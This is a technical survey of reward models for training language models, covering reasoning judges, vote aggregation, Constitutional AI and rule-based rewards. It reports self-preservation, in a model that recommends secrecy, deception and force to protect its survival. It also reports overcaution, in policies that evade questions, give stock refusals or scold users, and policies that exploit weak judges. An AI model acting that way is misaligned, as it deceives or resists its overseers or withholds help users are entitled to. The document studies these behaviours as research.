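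Critic-RM's final model learns first to write critiques and then to predict a score from the answer and the critique together. The better of two variants scored 90.5% on RewardBench, against 86.4% for a scalar model trained on the same preference pairs. Averaging the scores from 32 critiques raised this to 91.0%. With a tenth of the labels, Critic-RM still beat the scalar model trained on the same data. On an unfamiliar set of human preferences from Reddit, though, it led by only about one point (66.2% against 65.1%).

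Critic-RM scores each answer separately, which suits policy training, but most generative reward models still compare two answers. *CE-RM* (2026), which introduces another single-answer model, attributes this partly to preference datasets, most of which consist of pairs, so a pairwise verdict is easy to check against the label. Single-answer models can still learn from pairs. In *IRPM* (2026), the judge writes several critiques and scores for the winning answer and several for the losing one, and training rewards each score according to how it compares with the other answer's scores.

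### From pairwise verdicts to a reward for each answer

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) needs a number for each answer in a group, but a pairwise judge only compares two answers at a time. One solution is to compare every answer with the same reference answer. GRAM scores each answer by the probability that it beats the reference, averaged over both orders of presenting the pair. *GRAM-R²* (2025), its successor, also scores answers against a reference but writes out its reasoning first.

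Reasoning makes these probabilities less informative. Once a rationale has concluded that the first answer is better, the next letter is almost certain to be "A". Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *RRC*, a later paper from the group behind GRAM. In a reward model that reasoned about one answer at a time, only 11.7% of the probabilities fell between 0.1 and 0.9. An answer that narrowly beats the reference therefore gets almost the same reward as one that beats it easily. GRPO's scaling then magnifies the small differences that remain, including noise.

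A judge that writes no rationale avoids the problem but loses the benefits of reasoning. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) uses such a judge for questions with a known answer, and the reward is the judge's confidence that a response matches that answer.

#### Better, similar or worse than a reference

Another approach is to use a coarse verdict. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), from the shopping company Shopee, describes the training of CompassMax-V3-Thinking, a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. When a reference answer exists, an 8-billion-parameter judge reasons about whether the policy's answer is better, similar or worse. The reward is 1 for better or similar and 0 for worse.

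Shopee's team wanted to prevent what they call advantage flipping, in which a small scoring error reverses the direction of the update for an answer. This can happen to answers near the group's average, because GRPO measures each answer against that average. With a fixed reference, an answer that the judge considers worse than the reference can never get a higher reward than one it considers at least as good. The judge must recognize ties, so the team added 6,000 tied pairs to its training data. On Shopee's own test set, the judge identified 98.8% of ties, compared with 51.2% for the company's earlier scalar model.

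The drawback is that pass/fail rewards lose detail. If six of eight answers are at least as good as the reference, GRPO's adjusted scores are +0.58 for each of the six and −1.73 for each of the other two, so the policy doesn't learn which of the six is best. If all eight pass, it learns nothing from them, and this becomes more common as the policy improves. Shopee reduced the number of groups with identical rewards by removing easy prompts and sampling more answers per prompt, but about 5% of groups still had them.

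#### Counting wins

*RRC* builds the reward from a ranking instead of the probabilities. In its first version, the judge compares every pair of answers in the group, and each answer's reward is proportional to its number of wins. Four answers with 3, 1, 2 and 0 wins get adjusted scores of +1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and −1.34.

Verdicts can form a cycle, in which the first answer beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. Wang and colleagues resolve cycles by looking for the ranking that contradicts the fewest verdicts. When the judge has run several times, they weight each verdict by its votes. This step improved results on one chat benchmark by 0.6 points with a small judge and 1.9 with a larger one.

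In this version, win counts probably don't reflect how much better one answer is than another, although the researchers argue that they do. Any complete ranking of four answers gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, whether the answers are nearly identical or range from excellent to useless. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which trains a model to handle personal information properly, keeps more of this detail. Its judge also compares all the pairs in a group, but it scores each comparison from −2 to +2 according to how strongly it prefers one answer.

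The second version of *RRC* compares each answer with a fixed set of reference answers, called anchors, and counts how many it beats. Two similar answers can now get the same reward, and a much better answer can get a much higher one. The anchors come from a model that does not change during training, so the standard stays the same as the policy improves. However, a policy that beats every anchor can gain no further reward.

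Comparing every pair among m answers takes m(m − 1)/2 comparisons, while comparing each answer with n anchors takes m × n. Anchors therefore save comparisons only when n is less than (m − 1)/2. The main experiments used eight answers and eight anchors, so the version with anchors needed 64 comparisons per prompt instead of 28, yet it finished training sooner.

### Gains and costs

The table below shows the results of the *RRC* experiments with an 8-billion-parameter policy and judges of the same size. The last column is the length-corrected share of comparisons in which a GPT-5 judge preferred the policy's answer to one from an older OpenAI model.

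| Source of the reward | Training time | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 8.2 hours | 33.2% |
| Probability of beating a reference | 10.5 hours | 35.8% |
| Wins within the group | 13.2 hours | 38.7% |
| Wins against anchors | 10.6 hours | 39.4% |
| Wins against anchors, 8 votes each | 11.8 hours | 41.3% |

Switching from a scalar to a generative model gained 2.6 points, and a better way of turning its verdicts into rewards gained up to 5.5 more. Extra computation alone does not explain the second gain. In a test with smaller judges, Wang and colleagues gave the probability method as many runs of the judge as the ranking method and averaged the results. The probability method reached 30.1%, compared with 36.4% for ranking within the group. The evaluation used another AI judge and no people, so the gains reflect that judge's preferences.

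Training time rose modestly, from 8.2 hours to between 10.5 and 13.2 without voting. This increase understates the extra computation, because the judges ran on eight GPUs in parallel and did much of their judging while the policy trained. The 10.6-hour figure also includes about an hour on 16 GPUs to prepare the anchors. Yu and colleagues likewise list the time needed to write critiques as a limitation of Critic-RM, especially for applications that need a fast response.

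A developer can avoid per-answer rewards by training directly on the judge's verdicts with direct preference optimization. Raychev and colleagues did this for creative writing. At each step the policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the policy trained on the pair unless the two verdicts disagreed. The researchers compared judges that reasoned with judges that gave only a letter, across several sizes of judge and policy.

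At every size, judges that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed set of stories. But judges that gave only a letter trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. When the judge and policy had 4 billion parameters each, the policy trained by the letter-only judge peaked at an Elo rating of 961, computed from wins and losses as in chess. The policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by the end of the main run.

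This result does not prove that reasoning harms training. The letter-only judges learned by imitation and the reasoning judges by reinforcement learning, so the difference could come from the training method. The Elo ratings came from a larger judge that also gave only a letter, and it may have favoured policies trained with letter-only judges. A limited follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive.

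## Reward models trained to reason before they judge

A judge's rationale is not necessarily useful, so the training of a deliberative reward model shapes the length and content of its reasoning to reach the correct verdict more often. Such models are usually called "reasoning reward models", a name Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed in *RM-R1*. Deliberative alignment is a different technique, in which the policy itself reasons about written rules before it answers.

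### Rewarding the right verdict

Developers train these judges much as they train a policy on mathematics problems. The judge reads a prompt and two answers, reasons about them, and names the better one. A program compares the verdict with a known label and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 or −1 for a mismatch. The judge writes several judgments of each pair, and GRPO then makes the successful ones more probable and the others less probable. This update applies to every word of the reasoning as well as to the verdict.

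Preference labels give judging a verifiable reward. A program that cannot grade poetry can still check whether the judge picked the poem that the label favours. Because the reward depends on the labels, the judge also learns their errors.

GRPO's reward scaling cancels the difference between giving a wrong verdict 0 and giving it −1. As in policy training, the judge learns nothing from a pair when all its judgments of that pair get the same reward. The reward also does not measure the quality of the reasoning, so higher accuracy does not prove that the rationales are sound.

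Many training recipes begin with imitation. A model with little practice in judging may rarely produce reasoning worth reinforcing, so it first learns to copy a stronger model's judgments or its own successful attempts.

### DeepSeek-GRM

In April 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-GRM, an early and influential reward model trained to reason before it judges. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, which is based on Google's Gemma 2 27B. For each prompt, it writes principles that a good answer should meet, critiques the answers against them, and scores each one from 1 to 10. It reads all the answers together but scores them individually, so the same format works for one answer, two or many.

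A preliminary experiment suggested that the choice of principles matters. On RewardBench's difficult chat comparisons, Gemma picked the better answer 59.1% of the time without principles, 64.0% with principles it had written itself, and 68.0% with filtered principles from OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o did no better with its own unfiltered principles than with none. However, the researchers filtered the principles by keeping only those that had led to the correct verdict, which requires knowing the correct answers. A judge in use doesn't have those answers, so it has to learn which principles to write.

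Liu and colleagues call their training method self-principled critique tuning. It has two stages:

1. **Imitation.** The model judges each set of answers several times. The researchers discard judgments that do not give the best answer the highest score, along with any prompt on which every attempt succeeds, since it is too easy. They also collect some judgments made after telling the model which answer is best. The model then trains on the judgments that remain.
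2. **Reinforcement learning.** The model writes new principles, critiques and scores. It earns 1 if the best answer gets the highest score and −1 otherwise. A strong KL penalty keeps the output in the right format.

When the model was told the best answer, it sometimes took shortcuts in its critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. Removing the judgments made with this hint from the imitation stage reduced accuracy less than removing those made without it.

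Each training stage raised the model's average score by only about one percentage point. The full model averaged 69.9% across four sets of benchmark comparisons, compared with 68.8% without reinforcement learning and 68.7% without imitation of its own judgments. When it wrote no principles, it averaged 67.5%, slightly below the 67.8% of an ordinary judge built from the same base model and compatible data.

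#### Combining many judgments

The model can also judge the same answers repeatedly, with different principles each time. The answers appear in a new random order for each judgment, and each answer's final score is the sum of its scores. Suppose one answer gets 7, 6 and 8 in three judgments and another gets 7, 7 and 5. The first judgment is a tie, but the totals are 21 and 19. Summing gives finer distinctions and averages out some of the noise.

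Some judgments are poor, so Liu and colleagues trained a scalar model, the meta reward model, to predict whether a judgment is correct. It scores all the judgments, and only the higher-scoring half count towards the total. The table shows average accuracy on the same four sets of comparisons.

| Judgments sampled | All counted | Better half counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9% | – |
| 8 | 70.6% | 72.0% |
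| 32 | 71.0% | 72.8% |

Most of the benefit came from the first eight judgments. The gain is also smaller than it looks, because the 67.9% baseline comes from a judgment sampled with some randomness. A single judgment scored 69.9% when the model always chose the most probable next word. Compared with that score, 32 judgments added 1.1 points, or 2.9 with the filter. The gain was still enough for the 27-billion-parameter model to match, on RewardBench, a 671-billion-parameter model that had the same kind of training but judged only once.

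DeepSeek-GRM did poorly on problems with a right answer. On one set of comparisons between answers to such problems, it scored 59.8%, while a scalar model built from the same base scored 66.7%. Even with 32 filtered judgments, DeepSeek-GRM reached only 63.2%. A list of principles probably doesn't help much when the judge needs to work out the solution.

### RM-R1, J1, Reward Reasoning Models and Think-RM

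Other groups published similar judges in 2025. Chen and colleagues at the University of Illinois presented *RM-R1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues at Meta presented *J1*, and Hong, Yu and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Amazon presented *Think-RM*. *Reward Reasoning Model* introduced the RRM family of judges. All four used reinforcement learning with a reward for the right verdict, but they differed in data and output.

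| Judge | Labelled data | Imitation stage | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 (7–32B) | Part of an 80,000-pair public dataset, plus about 18,000 coding and mathematics pairs | 8,700 judgments by stronger models | Choice between two answers |
| J1 (8B, 70B) | 22,000 synthetic pairs | None | Choice between two, or a score for one |
| RRM (7–32B) | About 420,000 pairs, many synthetic | None, but starts from models already trained to reason | Choice between two |
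| Think-RM (8B) | 4,000–6,000 pairs | Long judgments by a reasoning model | Choice between two, or a graded preference |

#### Solving the problem first

RM-R1 first classifies the prompt as a reasoning task or a chat task. For a reasoning task, it solves the problem itself and compares both answers with its solution. For a chat task, it writes a weighted rubric and explains the weights before comparing the answers. For a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, for example, RM-R1 gave accuracy a weight of 40% and chose an answer with explanations over a bare list. A version trained without the imitation stage chose the list because it was organized and comprehensive. RM-R1's reasoning was partly wrong, however, because it marked the list down for including vision loss, which the disease can cause.

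Chen and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time to a 32-billion-parameter model. Its RewardBench score rose from 85.8% to 89.5% with reinforcement learning alone, then to 90.1% with rubrics, 90.8% with sorting by type and 91.4% with imitation. They conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, though it accounted for about two thirds of the gain. Training without imitation also became unstable towards the end.

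#### Making labels without people

J1 avoids human preference labels by creating pairs in which one answer should be worse. For ordinary requests, a language model alters the request slightly and answers the altered version. That answer is paired with a proper answer to the original. For mathematics problems, the worse answer is a wrong one. Training on these pairs raised the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B on Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a large benchmark, from 65.8% to 69.6%. An older method based on direct preference optimization had reached 67.9% with the same data.

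Nearly all of J1's gain came from problems with known answers, where accuracy rose from 65.7% to 72.9%. On pairs labelled by human preference, accuracy rose only from 65.9% to 66.3%. The synthetic data may be partly responsible, because it trains the judge to notice errors and ignored instructions but contains little about taste.

Whitehouse and colleagues also tried to keep answer order from affecting the verdict. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model changed its verdict on 44% of PPE's known-answer pairs when the order was reversed. Training on both orders lowered this to 37%, and rewarding the model only when both verdicts were right lowered it to 29%.

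A version of J1 that scores one answer at a time is unaffected by the order of the answers. It still learns from pairs, receiving a reward when the better answer gets the higher score. It ranked 53.8% of pairs correctly, while the best pairwise version was right in both orders on 43.9%. But this comparison favours the scoring version, because random scores would rank about half the pairs correctly, while random verdicts would be right in both orders only a quarter of the time.

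Some of the smaller differences between versions of J1 are probably noise. Penalizing wrong verdicts with −1 instead of 0 lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score on a test of 205 pairs from 48.3% to 42.0%, but raised its score on another test by 2.9 points. Standard GRPO would cancel this change in the reward, so the two versions should have learned nearly the same thing.

#### Separating reasoning from training data

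A deliberative judge can beat an older reward model simply because it has better data or a stronger base model. The RRM experiments control for this with DirectJudge, which uses the same base models and training data but gives its verdict without reasoning. The table shows accuracy on each part of RewardBench.

| Type of comparison | 7B, direct | 7B, reasoning | 32B, direct | 32B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
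| Chat | 86.0% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 94.7% |
| Difficult chat | 69.7% | 70.4% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| Safety | 85.5% | 80.7% | 89.5% | 90.7% |
| Reasoning | 79.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 98.3% |
| Overall | 80.2% | 82.2% | 90.4% | 91.2% |

Reasoning improved verdicts on mathematics and code by 7 to 10 points. Its effect elsewhere was mixed. The larger model lost four points on difficult chat and the smaller one lost five on safety, so the overall gain was small.

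Chen and colleagues ran a similar test. Given the same data, RM-R1 averaged 81.2% on three benchmarks, and a version trained only to give the answer averaged 77.4%. The measured benefit of reasoning depended heavily on the benchmark. It was half a point on RewardBench, 3.7 points on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices subtle errors despite differences in style, and 7.1 points on RMB.

#### One long judgment or many short ones

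Think-RM tests whether longer reasoning makes a better judge. Hong and colleagues had a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, write ten judgments of each pair of responses in a human-labelled dataset, and kept the longest one that reached the correct verdict. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate these judgments, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. On every benchmark, training on the longest correct judgments gave better results than training on the shortest, though the judge also wrote more.

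The researchers compared this judge with one that had learned to write short rationales from the same data. The results below are for RM-Bench.

| Judge | Accuracy | Tokens per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| One short rationale | 67.5% | 401 |
| Majority of 16 short rationales | 68.6% | 6,341 |
| Long reasoning, imitation only | 75.2% | 3,229 |
| Long reasoning, after reinforcement learning | 75.1% | 1,799 |

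One long judgment was more accurate than a vote over 16 short ones and used less than a third as many tokens. The advantage was much smaller on HelpSteer3, a benchmark closer to the training data, where long reasoning scored 73.3% and voting scored 72.2%. Reinforcement learning then cut the length of the judgments by almost half without reducing accuracy, so much of the reasoning the model had learned by imitation was unnecessary.

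### Why voting adds so little

If a judge is right 65% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of three judgments is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 ≈ 0.72

Taking the majority vote of three judgments raises accuracy from 65% to about 72% if their errors are independent, but leaves it at 65% if they always make the same errors.

Repeated judgments from a real judge tend to share errors much more than they err independently. J1's smaller model was right on 59.8% of PPE comparisons. If its errors were independent, a majority of 31 such judgments would be right about 87% of the time, but voting over 32 judgments reached only 61.3%. Voting raised the larger model's accuracy from 69.6% to 70.4%. In the RRM experiments, 16 votes added 2.6 points for the 7-billion-parameter judge and 0.7 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

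This happens because pairs differ in difficulty. If a judge has a 90% chance of being right on an easy pair, voting makes a correct result nearly certain. If it has only a 40% chance on a misleading pair, a majority of three is right 35% of the time, and adding more votes lowers that figure further. Voting removes the randomness in a judge's verdicts but reinforces any consistent mistake. DeepSeek's meta reward model can do better than a simple vote because it may identify a correct minority judgment.

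Using different models as judges doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. The best judges tended to fail on the same difficult cases, and a majority vote of the top three beat the best single judge by only about a point. At least one judge in the pool was right in 99% of the cases, but majority voting was a poor way to find the correct verdict.

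When there are many candidate answers, extra judgments can instead be used to compare more of them. RRM can run a knockout tournament, which finds a winner among 32 answers in 31 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair takes 496. In a test with eight answers to each mathematics problem, the knockout winner was correct 90.0% of the time, compared with 90.3% for the winner of a fuller set of comparisons. But a knockout only picks a winner, and policy training usually needs a score for each answer.

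### When longer reasoning does not help

The best evidence that longer reasoning makes judges more accurate comes from RM-R1. Chen and colleagues trained separate versions of a 14-billion-parameter judge with limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens, and accuracy rose with the limit. RRM also became more accurate with a higher limit, but the researchers tested it by cutting off a judge that had learned to reason for longer. An interrupted judge may do worse than one trained to be brief, so RM-R1's design is fairer.

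Reasoning also helps reward models outside mathematics and code. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) reports that reasoning usually improved judgments of Chinese legal answers, whichever language the judge reasoned in. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), small judges learned from reasoning that a larger judge produced at different levels of effort. Those trained on low-effort reasoning, which averaged about 43 tokens, agreed with the larger judge less often, and policies trained with them exploited their weaknesses more.

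Other tests found little or no benefit. Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, a model known for long reasoning, on 300 RewardBench comparisons, and it did worse than a 236-billion-parameter judge that had only been through their imitation stage. R1 had no special training as a judge and the sample was small, but the result suggests that a model good at solving problems is not necessarily a good judge of general answers.

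Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined this transfer in *Reasoning Is Not Free*. They used Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, which can answer with or without reasoning, so each model served as its own control. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding, but it helped little and sometimes did harm in safety and factual knowledge. The researchers read individual judgments and found that the harm came from irrelevant considerations the judge had introduced while reasoning. Reasoning also used more tokens, from 3.4 times as many on one dataset to 11.2 times as many on another.

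The benefit of reasoning seems to shrink as judges improve. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for judges that handle images and text, found consistent gains from reasoning in models with 8 billion parameters. Among models with about 30 billion, one showed no significant gain, while another judged reasoning tasks better and open-ended ones slightly worse. In *OSReward*, more reasoning raised the weakest judge's score by a few points and the strongest judge's hardly at all. A stronger judge may reach the right verdict in a single pass where a weaker one needs to reason. But RM-R1's training, which includes much more than letting the model reason, helped larger models more than smaller ones.

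A more accurate judge may also fail to produce a better policy. Hong and colleagues used Think-RM to train a policy on general chat prompts. They turned its verdicts into graded rewards by dividing each one by the length of its reasoning, on the theory that close comparisons take longer. After correction for answer length, the policy won 31.6% of comparisons with a reference model, while policies trained with short-rationale judges won 31.7% and 31.9%. All three beat a policy trained with a scalar model, which won 27.5%. Without the correction, Think-RM's policy appeared well ahead, but its answers were also much longer. Think-RM was barely more accurate than the short-rationale judge on the kind of prompts used in training, so its feedback was little better.

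The RRM results are somewhat more encouraging. A 7-billion-parameter policy scored 55.4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, after training on labels from the larger RRM, and 51.9 after training on labels from GPT-4o. However, the margins of error overlap. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because neither set of labels came from a judge like DirectJudge.

### Reasoning only when a quick verdict is uncertain

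The time spent reasoning adds up quickly in policy training. In tests by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), an 8-billion-parameter judge took 0.12 seconds to give a verdict directly and 27 seconds to reason first. Comparing every pair among eight answers requires 28 verdicts. Made one at a time, they would take about three seconds without reasoning and nearly 13 minutes with it.

Wu and colleagues' solution, *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, is a single model that can judge with or without reasoning first. It starts by computing the probabilities of "A" and "B" as its next word. If it is confident, the more probable letter is its verdict. Otherwise, the word "tie" is added to the end of the prompt and the model starts to reason. Confidence is measured in two ways. One measure is the gap between the two probabilities, which is only 0.12 if they are 0.55 and 0.43. The other falls when words besides "A"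 and "B" become more probable. The model reasons only if both measures are below their thresholds.

*CAMEL* (2026) also gives a quick verdict and reflects on it when confidence is low. The table shows each judge's average accuracy on RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, a set of difficult problems with objectively correct answers.

| Judge | Never reasons | Always reasons | Reasons when unsure |
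|---|---|---|---|
| *CAMEL* | 76.8% | 82.9% | 81.1% |
| *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, 4B | 76.9% | 81.5% | 81.4% |
| *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, 8B | 77.6% | 84.2% | 84.3% |

The larger Fast-Slow model used 22.5% fewer tokens than when it always reasoned, with no loss of accuracy. The reduction was 39% on RewardBench but only 6% on JudgeBench, where few of its quick verdicts were confident. Selective reasoning therefore does little to reduce token use on the hardest material, which also takes the most tokens to judge.

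Reasoning can also turn a correct verdict into a wrong one. On JudgeBench, it corrected the 8-billion-parameter model's quick verdict in 25.7% of comparisons and made a correct one wrong in 18.1%. Wu and colleagues attribute some of these errors to overthinking. Random variation may explain others, since a reasoning judge can reach different verdicts on different attempts. A perfect rule for choosing between the quick and reasoned verdicts would have scored 90.3%, compared with the model's 73.0%.

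A judge can be confidently wrong, so confidence is an imperfect guide to when it can skip reasoning. Across the three benchmarks, the model accepted 5,687 quick verdicts, of which 214 were wrong. Reasoning would have corrected only 64 of these, so skipping it added few errors. The model got the other 150 wrong even when it reasoned.

In *Reason Only When Needed*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) use agreement instead of confidence to decide when a model should reason. Their model gives several quick answers in parallel and accepts the most common one if at least 80% agree. About 58% of the benchmark prompts reached that threshold. For the rest, the model writes several chains of reasoning and a small scoring model picks the best, much as DeepSeek's meta reward model filters judgments. Like voting, this approach can accept a wrong answer when the quick answers share an error.

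Before the judge gives any verdict, a developer can also decide whether it should reason. Zhang and colleagues trained a small router network to predict from the prompt and the answers whether reasoning is worth the extra compute. They trained it to maximize accuracy within an average compute budget. On material like its training data, the router matched or exceeded the accuracy of always reasoning, with about half the compute.

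A router trained on comparisons where reasoning takes little compute may exceed such a compute budget on new comparisons where reasoning takes more. The researchers reduced this risk by giving extra weight in training to the examples that required the most compute and to those that the judge was likely to get wrong. In one test, reasoning took 3.4 times as much compute as a direct verdict in the training data and 4.7 times as much in the new data. The version that gave extra weight only to the examples requiring the most compute consistently stayed within its budget but lost some accuracy.

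More labels can also make up for a lack of reasoning. Wu and colleagues compared their 8-billion-parameter Fast-Slow judge with Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model built from the same base. The scalar model averaged 83.2% on the three benchmarks, just 1.1 points lower, and did slightly better on JudgeBench. It was trained on about 20 million annotations, and the Fast-Slow judge on 20,000 labelled pairs. A developer with few labels therefore has more reason to use a deliberative judge than a developer with millions, especially if the judge has to score every answer in a long training run.

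## Feedback from a written constitution

A judge trained on preference labels learns its standard from thousands of examples, and people cannot tell what that standard is by reading the labels. A constitution states in writing the principles a model should follow, and developers use it in training. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the approach at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted an assistant that was harmless without being evasive, and a training target that people could read and revise without collecting new labels. In the first stage of their method, a model corrects its own answers and a second model learns from the corrections. In the second stage, an AI judge compares answers and the policy trains on the judge's preferences.

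### Critique and revision

The first stage starts with a model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful, so it complies with many harmful requests. Bai and colleagues gave it about 183,000 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of these and a language model had written the rest. Each prompt goes through the same steps:

1. The model answers. Asked for help with hacking a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app.
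2. It critiques the answer under one of 16 principles, drawn at random. One principle asks for the ways in which the answer is harmful, unethical or illegal, and the model replies that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy.
3. It rewrites the answer to remove the problem. The new answer advises against the hacking and mentions legal trouble.
4. It repeats the second and third steps with newly drawn principles until it has written four revisions.

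The researchers then trained a fresh pretrained model to imitate the revisions. They mixed in the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests so that the new model would stay useful.

The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later ones made minor changes. The critiques were often wrong. In an example about shoplifting, the fourth critique was that frank talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although nothing in the prompt suggests that a child is asking. Small models wrote less harmful revisions when they wrote critiques first, but critiques made almost no difference for large models. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. Adding principles did not make the revisions less harmful, but it made them more varied, which helps reinforcement learning find better answers.

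### Comparisons under a principle

In the second stage, the first-stage model generates two answers, A and B, to each harmful prompt. The judge, a pretrained language model, is given the conversation, both answers and one of 16 principles, again drawn at random. One principle is to choose the less harmful answer, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The judge's probabilities for "A" and "B" become the label, and the rest of training follows the standard RLAIF procedure. Varying the principle gave a more robust reward model than using the same one for every label.

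Bai and colleagues also tried a judge that reasoned before choosing. Its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on them gave more extreme answers, so the researchers limited the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a target of 0.6 trains the reward model towards a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, compared with about 4.6 for a target of 0.99.

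AI labels covered only harmlessness. The reward model was trained on 182,831 AI comparisons of harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, so people supplied about 43% of its data. The helpful model that wrote and revised the answers in the first stage had also been trained on human labels. Bai and colleagues expected that AI feedback could eventually teach helpfulness as well, but they did not test this.

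Crowdworkers then talked with pairs of 52-billion-parameter policies and chose the better answer at each turn. They found the constitutional policies more harmless and not much less helpful than a policy trained on human labels for both qualities. The constitutional policies were also almost never evasive, while the other policy often gave stock refusals.

This comparison favours the constitutional policies because Bai and colleagues asked these crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were harmless. The people who labelled the older harmlessness data had no such instruction and often rewarded evasion. New human labels collected under the new instruction might have worked just as well, but collecting them would have taken far longer than writing new principles. This difference in speed is one of the main arguments for the method.

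With too much training, some policies scolded users or ended their replies to hostile prompts with stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers, and the behaviour seemed to improve, though they judged this only by reading samples.

### One general principle or many specific ones

The 16 principles were chosen for research convenience, which left open how detailed a constitution needs to be. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) examined this question using a subtler kind of harm. The researchers asked a model trained only for helpfulness how it would protect something essential to its survival. The model recommended secrecy, deception and, if necessary, force.

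The researchers wrote two constitutions to discourage such answers. The specific one had four principles for each of five traits, including stated desires for power and self-preservation. The general one had nine wordings of the idea that the AI should do what is best for humanity. Under one wording, the better response is the one that someone who "deeply loves humanity" would prefer.

In the cleanest test, Kundu and colleagues compared two reward models trained on the same questions and answers. The labels for one were based on specific principles, and the labels for the other on a general principle about the good of humanity. On nine sets of questions about power, survival and related traits, the specific principles did somewhat better on average, but the general one came close on several traits. The general principle did worst on an AI's insistence on its own identity, where its reward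 model scored the harmless answer higher only about 60% of the time, perhaps because that trait has little obvious connection to the good of humanity. The general principle worked well only in the largest reward model, which had 175 billion parameters.

Another reward model learned from the general idea and a wider range of questions. It recognized ordinary harmful answers better than a reward model trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, even though none of its training questions targeted ordinary harms. The test consisted of 500 comparisons on which four crowdworkers agreed.

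The policies are harder to compare. Those trained on the general idea expressed less interest in power and survival than an ordinary Constitutional AI policy. However, their reward models were trained on about 98,000 comparisons on those topics, while the ordinary policy's reward model was trained on prompts about conventional harm, so either the questions or the principles could explain the difference. The results for conventional harm are more informative. When the general idea was combined with human helpfulness labels, crowdworkers rated the resulting policy nearly as harmless as the ordinary one and about as helpful.

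Kundu and colleagues also trained a policy on the general idea without any human helpfulness labels in its reward model. After about 250 steps it began evading questions by telling users to consult human experts, and its helpfulness kept falling. It still scored as the safest of the three policies on an automatic measure of harmfulness, because that measure did not penalize evasion. The human labels had therefore been preventing this evasiveness.

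The researchers concluded that a general principle can partly replace a long list of specific ones, but that specific principles give finer control over particular harms. They were most concerned that a general principle leaves the AI to decide what is good for humanity. The AI's interpretation depends on its pretraining text and will probably vary by language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, adds that developers may struggle to detect the resulting bias before releasing a model.

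Long lists of principles can often be shortened. *C3AI* (2025) used a statistical method to pick 15 of Anthropic's 58 principles for training, though four of the 15 still concerned cultural sensitivity.

### Rules that a judge checks one at a time

OpenAI's rule-based rewards use detailed rules instead of broad principles. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) argue that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the judge too much discretion. A company needs to control both which requests its model refuses and how it refuses them. Human labels had not given OpenAI this control. In one experiment, some annotators favoured responses that gave users at risk of self-harm a US hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries.

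The method divides the company's policy into propositions that are true or false of an answer, such as that it contains a short apology or that it judges the user. An AI judge estimates the probability that each proposition is true. Written rules then define which combinations of propositions are ideal, less good or unacceptable for each kind of request. A request for criminal advice calls for a brief apology and a refusal, a message about self-harm calls for a sympathetic reply, and a harmless request calls for an answer.

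The probabilities become a reward through a weighted sum. If φ_i is the judge's probability for proposition i and w_i is its weight, an answer receives

R_total = R_helpful + Σ w_i × φ_i

where R_helpful is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. The full method also includes probabilities for whole classes of answer, such as "ideal". To set the weights, the researchers generated answers of known quality to each prompt. For a better answer a and a worse answer b, the loss is

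max(0, 1 + R_total(b) − R_total(a))

which falls to zero once the better answer leads by at least 1.

Suppose a request should be refused, and the helpfulness model scores a polite refusal 0.2 and a harmful answer 1.4. The proposition "refuses" has a weight of 2, and "judgmental" has a weight of −1. If the judge assigns the refusal probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 for these, its total is 0.2 + 1.9 − 0.05 = 2.05. If the harmful answer gets 0.05 and 0.02, its total is 1.4 + 0.1 − 0.02 = 1.48. The refusal now ranks first, but only by 0.57, so the loss is 0.43 and training adjusts the weights to widen the gap.

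Each kind of request has only about 20 weights, which a laptop can fit in minutes. The researchers labelled just 518 answers by hand to refine the judge's prompts. The table shows how the trained policies did when team members judged their answers without knowing which policy had written them.

| Policy's training | No disallowed content | Safe requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
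| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

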